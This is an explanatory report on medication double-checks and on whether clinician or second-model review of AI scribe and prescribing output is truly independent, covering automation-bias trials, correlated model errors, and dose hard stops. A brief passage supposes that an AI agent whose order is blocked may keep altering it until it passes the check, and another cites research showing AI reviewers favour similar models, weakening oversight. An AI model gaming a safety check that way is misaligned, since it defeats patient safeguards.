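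Two nurses checking together caught more errors than one nurse checking alone. When Westbrook (2026) writes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that the nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, the figure describes how one nurse performed within a pair.

Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the errors, and pairs missed 22.3%. If each member of a pair had missed 33.7% and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have missed only about 11% (33.7% × 33.7%).

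The shortfall came mainly from nurses with less than five years' experience. They caught 73.0% of the errors alone and 67.0% with an independent double check, a difference that could be due to chance. More experienced nurses caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% with a double check, which is close to the 86% that the same calculation predicts.

The likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. If a nurse checks less carefully because a colleague will look next, the second check has to catch the extra errors the nurse misses before it adds any safety.

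The trial shows that independent checks can work, at least for experienced nurses in a simulation, but it leaves open whether a busy hospital can get nurses to do them. Westbrook reports that the nurses overwhelmingly considered such checks unfeasible on busy wards.

### Why checks fail

Second checks can miss errors because of habit. A nurse who checks dozens of correct syringes may start to approve them without really looking. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) reports on 86 pairs of hospital staff in Switzerland who prepared morphine for a fictitious patient. Their department required an independent double check for opioids, but the typical pair completed one of its seven elements. The most commonly completed element was checking the dose, which 48% of the pairs did, while 24% checked the patient's identity. Each of the four planted errors was missed by at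 least 37% of the pairs.

A checker may stay silent out of deference, or the first nurse may ignore a justified doubt for the same reason. In some of the double-checking pairs that Douglass and colleagues studied, one nurse suspected a problem and the other wrongly reassured them. Trust also weakens a check, even without any conversation, because people look less carefully at the work of a colleague they consider reliable.

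Each person also takes less responsibility for a check when two people share it. Interviewees in *Double checking medicines* described this problem, along with deference, checking without thinking and lack of time. To keep each nurse responsible, hospitals could record each nurse's findings separately instead of having both sign one answer.

Interruptions are a common complaint, though how much they affect checking is less clear. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and listed interruptions among the main reasons nurses skip checks, along with heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague. But in McMullan and colleagues' rail simulation, interruptions had no measurable association with performance. They may do more to stop people from starting or finishing a check than to make them worse at checking.

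### Should hospitals keep double checks?

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. They rated only three as good. One of these found a significant reduction in errors, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

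ISMP disagreed with that conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It counted both good studies that measured effectiveness as favourable. One was the experiment by Douglass and colleagues, and the other was a Finnish observational study in which the odds of an error were less than half as high with double-checking. ISMP described those double checks as independent, but Westbrook's team wrote that the Finnish study had not defined the term.

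ISMP's stronger argument is that most of the studies didn't test what it recommends. It wants a few independent checks where an error would be most dangerous and no better safeguard exists, and it opposes double checks for every child or every high-alert medicine (one especially likely to cause serious harm when someone makes an error). For example, it considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the drug and the patient, but suggests that a second nurse may be the best safeguard against a wrongly programmed pump or a mixed-up line.

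ISMP also wants hospitals to look for steps that nobody checks. A chemotherapy dose often depends on the patient's body surface area, which the prescriber, the software and several pharmacists may all have calculated already. ISMP argues that asking a nurse to calculate it again is less useful than having someone confirm that the drug belongs on that day of the treatment cycle.

ISMP had said there was enough evidence that judicious independent checks are worth the effort. Westbrook's team, which includes some of the people who wrote the 2019 review, replied that the evidence doesn't support even this position and called for a large randomised trial. They are right that the lack of a good test of selective checking isn't evidence that it works. But their 2021 study couldn't test it either, because almost none of the checks were independent.

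Alsulami and colleagues found one randomised trial on real wards, which is old and only mildly encouraging. In 1992, researchers in an Australian geriatric hospital reported 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse added 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 medicines, or about 20 hours for each error prevented. The true figure may have been lower, because rates this small suggest that the researchers missed many errors.

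More recent evidence from an American children's intensive care unit favours dropping mandatory double checks. The unit replaced them with single checks for high-risk medicines and found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay across 37,968 doses over 40 months. This evidence is limited because staff report few of the errors that occur, and deaths and length of stay depend on many other things.

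*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to point the other way. Units that double-checked preparation only for high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked it for all drugs. But units with no double checks did not have significantly higher odds than those that checked all drugs. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to be more dangerous than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willing they were to report errors.

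The evidence justifies ending blanket double-checking requirements, which use a lot of nursing time for no clear benefit. The case for a few independent checks is plausible but rests mainly on simulations. It may be stronger in pharmacies, where staff can separate the two checks more easily. According to Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*, Westbrook advised pharmacists to keep following recommendations for independent checks until there was more research.

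Researchers in England plan a larger trial that will compare wards to test safe single-checking, as part of a five-year programme (Halligan, 2025). They will first run a feasibility study in three NHS hospital trusts, observing errors before and after wards reduce routine double checks. That study is due to run until April 2028 (ISRCTN, 2026), so results from the full trial are still years away.

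## Is a clinician's review of AI output an independent check?

Clinicians usually see the software's answer before working out their own, so their review is a primed check rather than an independent one. In experiments, people in this position often follow wrong advice and often miss errors that the software didn't flag. This weakens the standard reassurance about AI scribes, which Fox and colleagues mention at the start of their audit, that a clinician signs every note and so acts as a second checker. Giving the review to a second AI model doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

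### Who sees whose answer first

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with arthritis decides on methotrexate 10 mg once a week, but the scribe's draft has "once a day". A doctor who reads the draft and signs it is in much the same position as a nurse who hears "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", except that the doctor can compare the draft with their memory of the decision. A pharmacist reviewing an AI reading of a faxed prescription has no such memory, and has nothing to compare the reading with if the screen doesn't show the fax.

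If the doctor types the order first and software checks it afterwards, the doctor's answer is independent, because no software has influenced it. The software's answer is less independent, because a language model usually works from the doctor's own note. If the note leaves out the patient's kidney disease, the model can't account for it. Models also tend to treat the details in a prompt as true, as Omar and colleagues found when they included invented diseases in prompts.

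Hospitals can also have one model check another model's draft. Both usually work from the same transcript, so if speech recognition turned Cetraben into cetirizine, the checking model will find cetirizine in the transcript and pass the note.

| Arrangement | Who sees whose answer first | What each works from | Causes of error they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and a clinician signs | The clinician sees the AI's draft before writing anything | The AI uses the recording or the patient's record. The clinician uses the draft and memory | Wrong entries in the record, and anything the draft leads the clinician to misremember |
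| A clinician orders and AI checks | The AI receives the clinician's order | The clinician uses the patient and the record. The AI uses the record and the clinician's note | Missing or wrong information in the record, such as an old weight |
| One AI checks another | The checking model receives the first model's draft | Both use the same transcript or record | Misheard words, and similar training |

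A clinician's order is free of the software's influence only if the clinician writes it before seeing the software's output. The clinician still has to read the software's comments afterward and decide whether to change the order, which is another review of AI output.

### Alerts that made prescribing worse

Automation bias covers both following a machine's wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

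Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe prescription. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the unsafe prescription for another three, and missed it but flagged a safe one for the remaining three.

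| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the unsafe prescription | Cases in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but they did worse with wrong alerts than with none. They could open a standard drug reference with one click, and the researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

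The experiment doesn't separate the two failures completely. Whenever the software missed the unsafe prescription, it also raised a false alarm about another drug, so some participants may have stopped looking because they thought they had found the problem. The participants were all students, and few had training in electronic prescribing.

### Following a language model's wrong advice

An alert is usually a line or two long. A language model can add reasons and references, which might help a clinician spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

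*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

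Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases may have been about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, but it suggests that a training course isn't enough protection against flawed advice.

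Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

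Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, the system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

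In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, checking that a citation looks relevant seems to be poor protection against a wrong answer.

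Those experiments took place outside the clinicians' everyday work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 real records from 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians wrote a note and then asked GPT-4o to comment on it. Reviewers found a harmful suggestion in 115 of the comments, most often an inappropriate medicine. They judged that clinicians fully adopted the suggestion in 25 of these cases and partly adopted it in 42.

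The clinicians were less receptive to useful advice. They took up 58% of the harmful suggestions, at least in part, but the AI's comments led to a safer final note in only 118 (18%) of the 666 records in which the reviewers assessed a risk in the original note. The reviewers inferred the AI's influence from the notes, and some clinicians may have planned the harmful treatment anyway. Follow-up found that no patient had been harmed.

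A checker can also misread the work it is checking. In one of the Kenyan records, the model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and lost accuracy in 12 of those 120, a far lower rate than in the other studies. A likely reason is that they had the tissue image in front of them and could check the prediction directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

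### Missing what the software missed

Most of the recent experiments tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Fewer tested whether clinicians notice what an AI system left out, though omissions are common in scribes' notes and in treatment advice.

One exception is a 2025 experiment led by Biro, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as incorrect statements. This is the closest test of how clinicians usually work with AI scribes, editing a draft and then approving it, although a message is shorter than a note and the physicians hadn't just seen the patient.

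Another way to judge a clinician's review is to compare a clinician working with AI to the AI alone. If the review were an independent check, the clinician would catch some of the AI's mistakes and the pair would do better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians using conventional resources, but physicians working with AI were not necessarily better than the AI alone. In the treatment-planning experiment with GPT-5.4, physicians with AI scored below the leading models.

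The comparison undermines the assumption that adding a clinician must remove errors. It doesn't show that clinicians should leave the decision to the model, because a written case includes everything the AI needs, while a real patient may have said or shown something that nobody typed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A hospital could have a second model, ideally from another company, review the output instead of a tired clinician. How much this helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases.

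Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two strong models that agree on a "wrong" answer are sometimes right.

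*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. It also reports that AI reviewers give higher scores to models that resemble them, so a hospital that wants a critical second opinion may not get one from a similar model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to calculate the effect on a double check. Suppose the first model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second accepts a share *p*₂. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

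*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the result if the errors are unrelated, and the rest is the extra overlap. Suppose one model accepts 10% of wrong doses and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 5 in every 1,000 wrong doses. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 25 in 1,000. If the first model makes every mistake that the second makes, both accept 50 in 1,000, and the first model catches no wrong doses that the second misses.

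Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on simple factual claims. By one method, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but both models accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9% versus 9.8%). By another method, both accepted a false claim slightly more often when the families differed (8.9% versus 8.4%). Both methods used signals inside the models instead of their written answers, though errors in the written answers were correlated to a similar degree. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

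Adding more models has the same limitation. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that a panel of nine leading AI reviewers provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user gives both models two claims that can't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. A hospital could do the same with two incompatible statements about a dose. But the test won't catch the more dangerous case, in which both models consistently prefer the wrong dose.

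None of these studies measured shared errors in prescriptions. A second model may still be worth having, particularly if it is more accurate than the first or can use information the first didn't have, such as the patient's kidney test results. But a hospital shouldn't assume that multiplying the two error rates gives the remaining risk.

### Why AI reviewers overlook omissions

AI reviewers have particular trouble with missing information. In their companion paper to the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues started with notes that matched a list of facts from each consultation. They removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others, then asked AI reviewers to compare the notes with the transcripts.

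The researchers first tested whether a reviewer scored the damaged note below the intact one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Eight versions of the reviewer did so for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of notes with an omission. The reviewer that Fox and colleagues run in their own product did no better on omissions, at 52%.

A clinic has only one note to review, with no intact copy to compare it with. In the single-note test, the version with the best score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Another version flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also flagged 32% of the complete ones. A model from a different company did somewhat better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and no more than 4% of the others.

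Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no words to check. If a note mentions nifedipine, a reviewer can search the transcript for it, but a reviewer looking for omissions has no particular word to search for.

The proposed remedy is to have the software list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one is in the note. For the arthritis patient, the list might include "takes methotrexate once a week" and "allergic to penicillin". One system built this way found 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. It also named the missing fact, so the doctor doesn't have to search for it. A version that costs less to run found 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. It had more computing time to reason than the ordinary reviewers did, which may explain part of its advantage.

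This follows the same order as an independent double check, but even the better system missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Neither system could reliably detect that a fact was missing from one part of a note when it appeared in another. That could matter for prescribing if a medicine appears in the history but not in the medication list.

### Is a signature enough?

There is a reasonable case for relying on the doctor's signature. The doctor was in the room, knows the patient and can correct the draft. Doctors already sign letters that secretaries type and answer for orders that junior colleagues enter. Signing also gives the doctor a professional reason to care whether the note is right.

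Ontario's AI scribe programme depends on doctors' review of the notes. OntarioMD, which advises the province's doctors on digital tools, issued guidelines for that review. The responsible minister said in the programme's defence that the errors had occurred in testing and not with patients, which is reassuring only if doctors catch such errors in practice.

The Auditor General of Ontario found that the province didn't require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the procurement, agreed with the auditor's recommendation that the software should require this confirmation, but promised only to explore with vendors whether future contracts could include it.

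If attestation were enforced, a note couldn't enter the record without some action by the doctor. But nothing in the audit shows that this would make anyone read more carefully. Doctors who dismiss most alerts could easily learn to tick the box without reading the note, and the record would then show a review that hadn't happened. Asking the doctor to confirm each new drug and dose separately might work better, though it would take longer and could become just as automatic.

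The box would also make it easier to blame the doctor. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could absorb the legal liability for errors over which they have limited control, much as a heat sink absorbs heat. Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association said at a trade show in Birmingham on 11 October 2026 that pharmacists risked becoming liability sinks too while the regulation of AI was in its infancy, according to Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*.

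The association has an obvious interest in protecting its members, but it isn't simply hostile to AI. In August it had published guidance whose stated purpose was neither to promote nor to discourage the technology (Marshall, 2026, *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*).

The experiments partly support the objection. If trained physicians predictably do worse when the software is wrong, some of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the software, set the workload and decided what the screen would show. Punishing the doctor who signed won't change the software, the workload or the screen. But a clinician who expects the vendor to take all the blame may have less reason to check. Holding clinicians responsible for reviewing carefully, and vendors and hospitals responsible for making careful review possible, would address both concerns.

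Britain has moved in that direction, but only as far as recommendations. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published its proposals on 10 September. It said that healthcare professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists shared responsibility among its themes. The government has not yet said how it will respond.

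In the *Pharmaceutical Journal* editorial *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, Marshall (2026) pointed out that the journal had told pharmacists more than 18 months earlier that clarity was needed.

### Designs that could restore independence

Hospitals could change how clinicians review AI output, instead of only asking them to be careful. Four designs seem promising, but researchers have tested some more than others.

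| Design | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Clinicians record their own answer before seeing the AI's | Yes, in diagnosis and pathology, with mixed results |
| The reviewer checks against the source instead of the draft | Yes for AI reviewers, with partial success. The clinician studies here didn't compare the two methods |
| The hospital plants known errors to measure vigilance | Yes as a research method, but apparently not as a routine safeguard for AI output |
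| Clinicians review fewer but riskier items | Apparently not for AI output |

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's prevents the AI from influencing the clinician's first answer, but the clinician can still abandon that answer later. The dermatology physicians answered first but still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

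The bias now affects the comparison, as it did for the second pharmacist in the interferon case. A recorded answer is still useful because it leaves evidence of a disagreement. If a doctor enters "weekly" and the AI drafts "daily", the software could hold the order and send both versions to a pharmacist, instead of letting the doctor quietly switch. Doctors would only need to enter the drug, dose and frequency for new prescriptions, though this would use up some of the time a scribe saves.

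The students in the 2017 experiment could open the drug reference at any time and still followed most of the false alarms, so making a source available isn't enough. Software could make it harder for a doctor to skip comparing the draft note with the recording. It could list every medicine mentioned in the transcript, mark those missing from the note and play the relevant few seconds of audio. This would help with omissions, which a doctor can't find by rereading the draft, but it wouldn't help if the patient had held up a box without naming the drug.

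Airports test whether security staff notice weapons by inserting images of fake ones into X-ray scans. A hospital could similarly put a wrong dose into an occasional AI draft, log whether the doctor corrected it, and remove it before the note reached the patient's record. The removal would have to be completely reliable, or the test could harm a patient.

The results would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. Suppose doctors catch 30% of the planted errors and correct 12 real ones in 1,000 notes. The notes probably contained about 40 real errors, so about 28 remain. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. It also requires many planted errors, because a doctor who catches 6 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 15% to 52%. So a hospital should use the results to judge the system as a whole before drawing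 conclusions about individual doctors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) argues for reserving double checks for the most dangerous steps, and clinicians could review AI output in a similar way. A hospital might require a careful review of allergies, new prescriptions and drugs such as methotrexate and insulin, and a lighter review of routine text. It should use fixed rules to choose which items get the careful review, because a model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to where it is wrong.

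Reviewing only the riskiest notes would catch more errors only if doctors read them closely enough. Suppose the riskiest 200 of the 1,000 notes contain 24 of the 40 errors. Doctors who review only those 200 would have to catch more than half of the 24 to beat the 12 they caught before. Catching fewer could still be worthwhile if the errors in those notes are the most harmful.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that clinicians review more carefully when they have less to review. When the software gave wrong alerts, students missed 79% of the unsafe prescriptions on lists of three medicines and 75% on lists of eight, so a shorter list didn't make them more vigilant. But each student saw only nine patients, so the experiment couldn't show whether a doctor would read more carefully with 10 drafts to review in a day instead of 50.

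## Which safeguards work even when nobody notices the error?

Some safeguards can stop a bad order even if the doctor doesn't read the draft carefully. Ordering software can refuse an impossible dose, and a scanner can reject the wrong box of medicine. These safeguards work well against orders that are impossible or contradict another record, but much less well against a normal dose of a real drug that is wrong for the patient. AI scribes have already made that mistake in tests. These safeguards matter most where no clinician approves the prescription, as Utah plans for some renewals.

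### What each safeguard would catch

The safest arrangement is for a language model to propose orders but never send them. Ordinary code then looks up the drug, puts the dose, unit and frequency in separate fields, and compares them with fixed limits. Instructing the model never to exceed a dose is not a hard stop, because the model may not comply.

| Safeguard | An AI error it would catch | An AI error it would miss |
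|---|---|---|
| The drug must come from a database | The model invents a product, such as "dimicillin" | The model hears "Cetraben" and writes cetirizine, which is a real drug |
| Dose, unit and frequency have separate, required fields | The draft says "methotrexate 10 mg" with no frequency | The draft has "daily" in the frequency field instead of "weekly" |
| A hard stop blocks doses above a maximum | The model hears 5 mg of gentamicin for a premature baby as 500 mg | The model records two paracetamol tablets as one |
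| A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine | An AI summary gives the wrong tablet strength, so the nurse fetches the wrong box | The order is wrong, and the box matches it |
| The order must include the reason for treatment | The model changes a drug for itching into one for blood pressure | The model swaps two drugs that both prevent blood clots |

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm a drug database prevents on its own, because hospitals usually introduce one along with the rest of an electronic prescribing system. But a database would clearly help with AI, since language models sometimes invent products that it wouldn't list.

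The evidence on separate fields is better, and most of it concerns what happens when people can also enter free text. Matvey Palchuk and colleagues (2010) examined 2,914 electronic prescriptions that contained both free text and structured fields, and found that the two contradicted each other in 16.1% of them. The researchers judged that most of these contradictions could harm a patient and that about a sixth could lead to hospital admission or death.

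A required field creates a new risk when a language model fills it in. A doctor who left out the frequency has to stop and choose one, but a model may enter the usual frequency, much as scribes have invented answers to complete the allergy field. The software should let the model enter "not stated" and should then block the order until a person supplies the missing information.

Some direct evidence supports dose limits. In an Israeli children's intensive care unit, Gili Kadmon and colleagues (2009) found errors in 8.2% of paper orders and 7.8% of orders after the unit switched to a computer. The rate fell to 4.4% when the software began limiting doses according to the child's weight. Other changes in the unit could explain part of the fall, but the results suggest that the limits reduced errors more than the switch from paper did.

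### The cost of blocking an order

A hard stop can also block an order that the patient needs. To test this, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to work with or without a nearly complete block on prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding.

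After 57.2% of the 194 blocks, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent cases in the other group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin.

Four delays in 194 blocks is about one in 50. The trial wasn't designed to count how many bleeds the block prevented, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm. But it does show why this was a poor choice for a hard stop, since some patients need both drugs and a doctor can manage the risk by monitoring their blood or adjusting the warfarin.

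A hard stop suits orders that are almost never right, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis or vincristine injected into the spinal canal. For less clear-cut orders, a warning is safer, even though doctors override most warnings.

When software blocks an AI agent's order, the order should go to a person, along with the original draft, and not back to the model for another attempt. A doctor whose order is rejected will usually wonder why, but an agent may just change the order until it passes. If the software rejects 500 mg of gentamicin as too much for a baby, the agent could try the highest dose allowed, which would still be wrong.

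### What barcode scanning can and can't do

Barcode scanning has some of the strongest evidence of any safeguard used at the bedside. Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) observed 14,041 doses at a Boston hospital while it introduced scanning together with an electronic medication chart. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses.

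The new chart took its entries directly from doctors' orders, so nobody had to copy them by hand. Transcription errors, which had affected 6.1% of the orders, disappeared. An AI tool that rewrites orders between the doctor's screen and the nurse's would reintroduce a transcription step.

Scanning also depends on staff more than it seems to. Ross Koppel and colleagues found in 2008 that nurses overrode the scanner's alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they charted. Some barcodes were torn or missing, and some nurses scanned a spare copy of the wristband instead of the one the patient was wearing.

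Even perfect scanning would confirm only that the tablets match the order, as it did for the 38½ tablets in San Francisco.

### A wrong drug that only the reason exposes

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'll give you hydroxyzine for the itching, 25 mg three times a day." The AI scribe transcribes the drug as "hydralazine" and drafts an order for 25 mg three times a day. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, so a patient who doesn't need it could faint and fall.

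The draft passes almost every check. Hydralazine is in the database. The dose, unit and frequency are all present, with no trailing zero or ambiguous abbreviation. Both drugs come as 25 mg tablets, and 75 mg a day is an ordinary dose of either. If the doctor signs, the pharmacy will dispense hydralazine and the barcode will match.

If the order must also include the reason for treatment, it reads "hydralazine 25 mg three times a day, for itching". Software can compare the drug with a list of its uses and hold the order, because hydralazine doesn't treat itching. If the label includes the reason, the pharmacist and the patient can catch the mistake too.

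Checking a drug against the reason for prescribing it works only if the reason comes from the doctor or the conversation. If the model wrongly chooses hydralazine for a patient with an itch and then fills in the reason from the drug, it will write "high blood pressure" and the order will look correct. Comparing the drug with the patient's list of diagnoses is also less reliable, because many patients with an itch have high blood pressure too.

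The closest evidence comes from William Galanter and colleagues (2013), who studied a Chicago hospital where software warned doctors when a drug matched none of the diagnoses on the patient's list. Over six years, 127,320 warnings led doctors to catch 32 orders they had placed for the wrong patient, or about one for every 4,000 warnings. That is few errors caught for so many interruptions, although the warnings also prompted doctors to update the lists.

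Requiring a reason should take less effort with a scribe than with a keyboard, because doctors often say the reason aloud anyway. If the reason doesn't match the drug, the software should ask the doctor to confirm the order rather than block it. In 2001, about a fifth of American office prescriptions for common drugs were for uses that the regulator hadn't approved, according to David Radley and colleagues (2006), and some of those uses are well established.

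### Testing with orders that should be stopped

A hospital can test its safeguards by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that rates hospitals, provides a set of fictional patients and orders for this purpose. A clinician enters them in the hospital's own software and records how it responds. Some of the orders would seriously injure or kill a real patient. Others are harmless and are included to identify software that warns about everything.

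David Classen and colleagues (2020) analysed the scores of 2,314 hospitals and found that the average rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, the average system still let about a third of the dangerous orders through without the right warning. Systems did much better at basic checks, such as those for allergies, than at checks that require a laboratory result or a diagnosis.

Hospitals could test an AI tool in the same way, with a few changes. The test should cover the whole chain, which for a scribe means playing recordings in which a doctor mumbles a drug name or changes a dose halfway through, then examining the resulting order. Testers should also feed bad drafts directly into the safety checks, because the hard stops would go untested if the model happened to produce only good drafts that day.

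Testing a language model once on each dangerous order isn't enough, because its answer can change between runs. A model that catches a particular dangerous order nine times out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test, but a 65% chance of missing the order at least once in ten tests.

The hospital should repeat the test after every model update, before the new version reaches patients. It should compare the results case by case, because an update could fix five errors and introduce five others without changing the total score. Some of the cases need to be new and private each time, since a vendor can tune its software to pass cases it has already seen. The hospital can't do any of this if the vendor changes the model without telling it, so the contract has to require notice.

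A tool that stops all 300 different dangerous orders in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, and the test doesn't cover dangers that its writers didn't think of.

### What an error report would need to record

Testing can't anticipate every failure, so hospitals also need to learn from the errors that happen. A report that says "wrong drug prescribed" doesn't reveal whether a doctor chose it, a scribe misheard it or a model recommended it. To be useful, a report would need to include:

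- the tool and the exact version of the model
- what the tool did, such as drafting the order, checking it or approving it
- what information the tool received, and its original output before anyone edited it
- what the clinician saw, and whether they accepted, changed or ignored it
- who or what caught the error, if anyone did.

A nurse who discovers a wrong dose at the bedside can't know most of this, so the software would have to save it and attach it to the report automatically. Researchers would also need to know how many orders the tool had handled so they could calculate an error rate.

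No large national reporting system appears to collect all of these details. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports to the FDA about medical devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, but 148 contained too little information to tell. Many AI scribes aren't regulated as medical devices in the United States, so errors involving them may never enter that database. In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, encouraged hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially but did not require it.

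Utah comes closer in its contract with Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, requires Doctronic to log every decision and tell pharmacists which renewals came from AI. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. If it learns that a renewal caused harm, it must report that too.

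That last condition is a weak point. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that when Doctronic renews a prescription, it doesn't alert the doctor who originally wrote it, but leaves that to the patient. The renewal appears in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines, but a doctor who treats a patient for a side effect may never look there or think to tell Doctronic.

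### How Utah's renewals work

Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. Patients can ask Doctronic to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The AI can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

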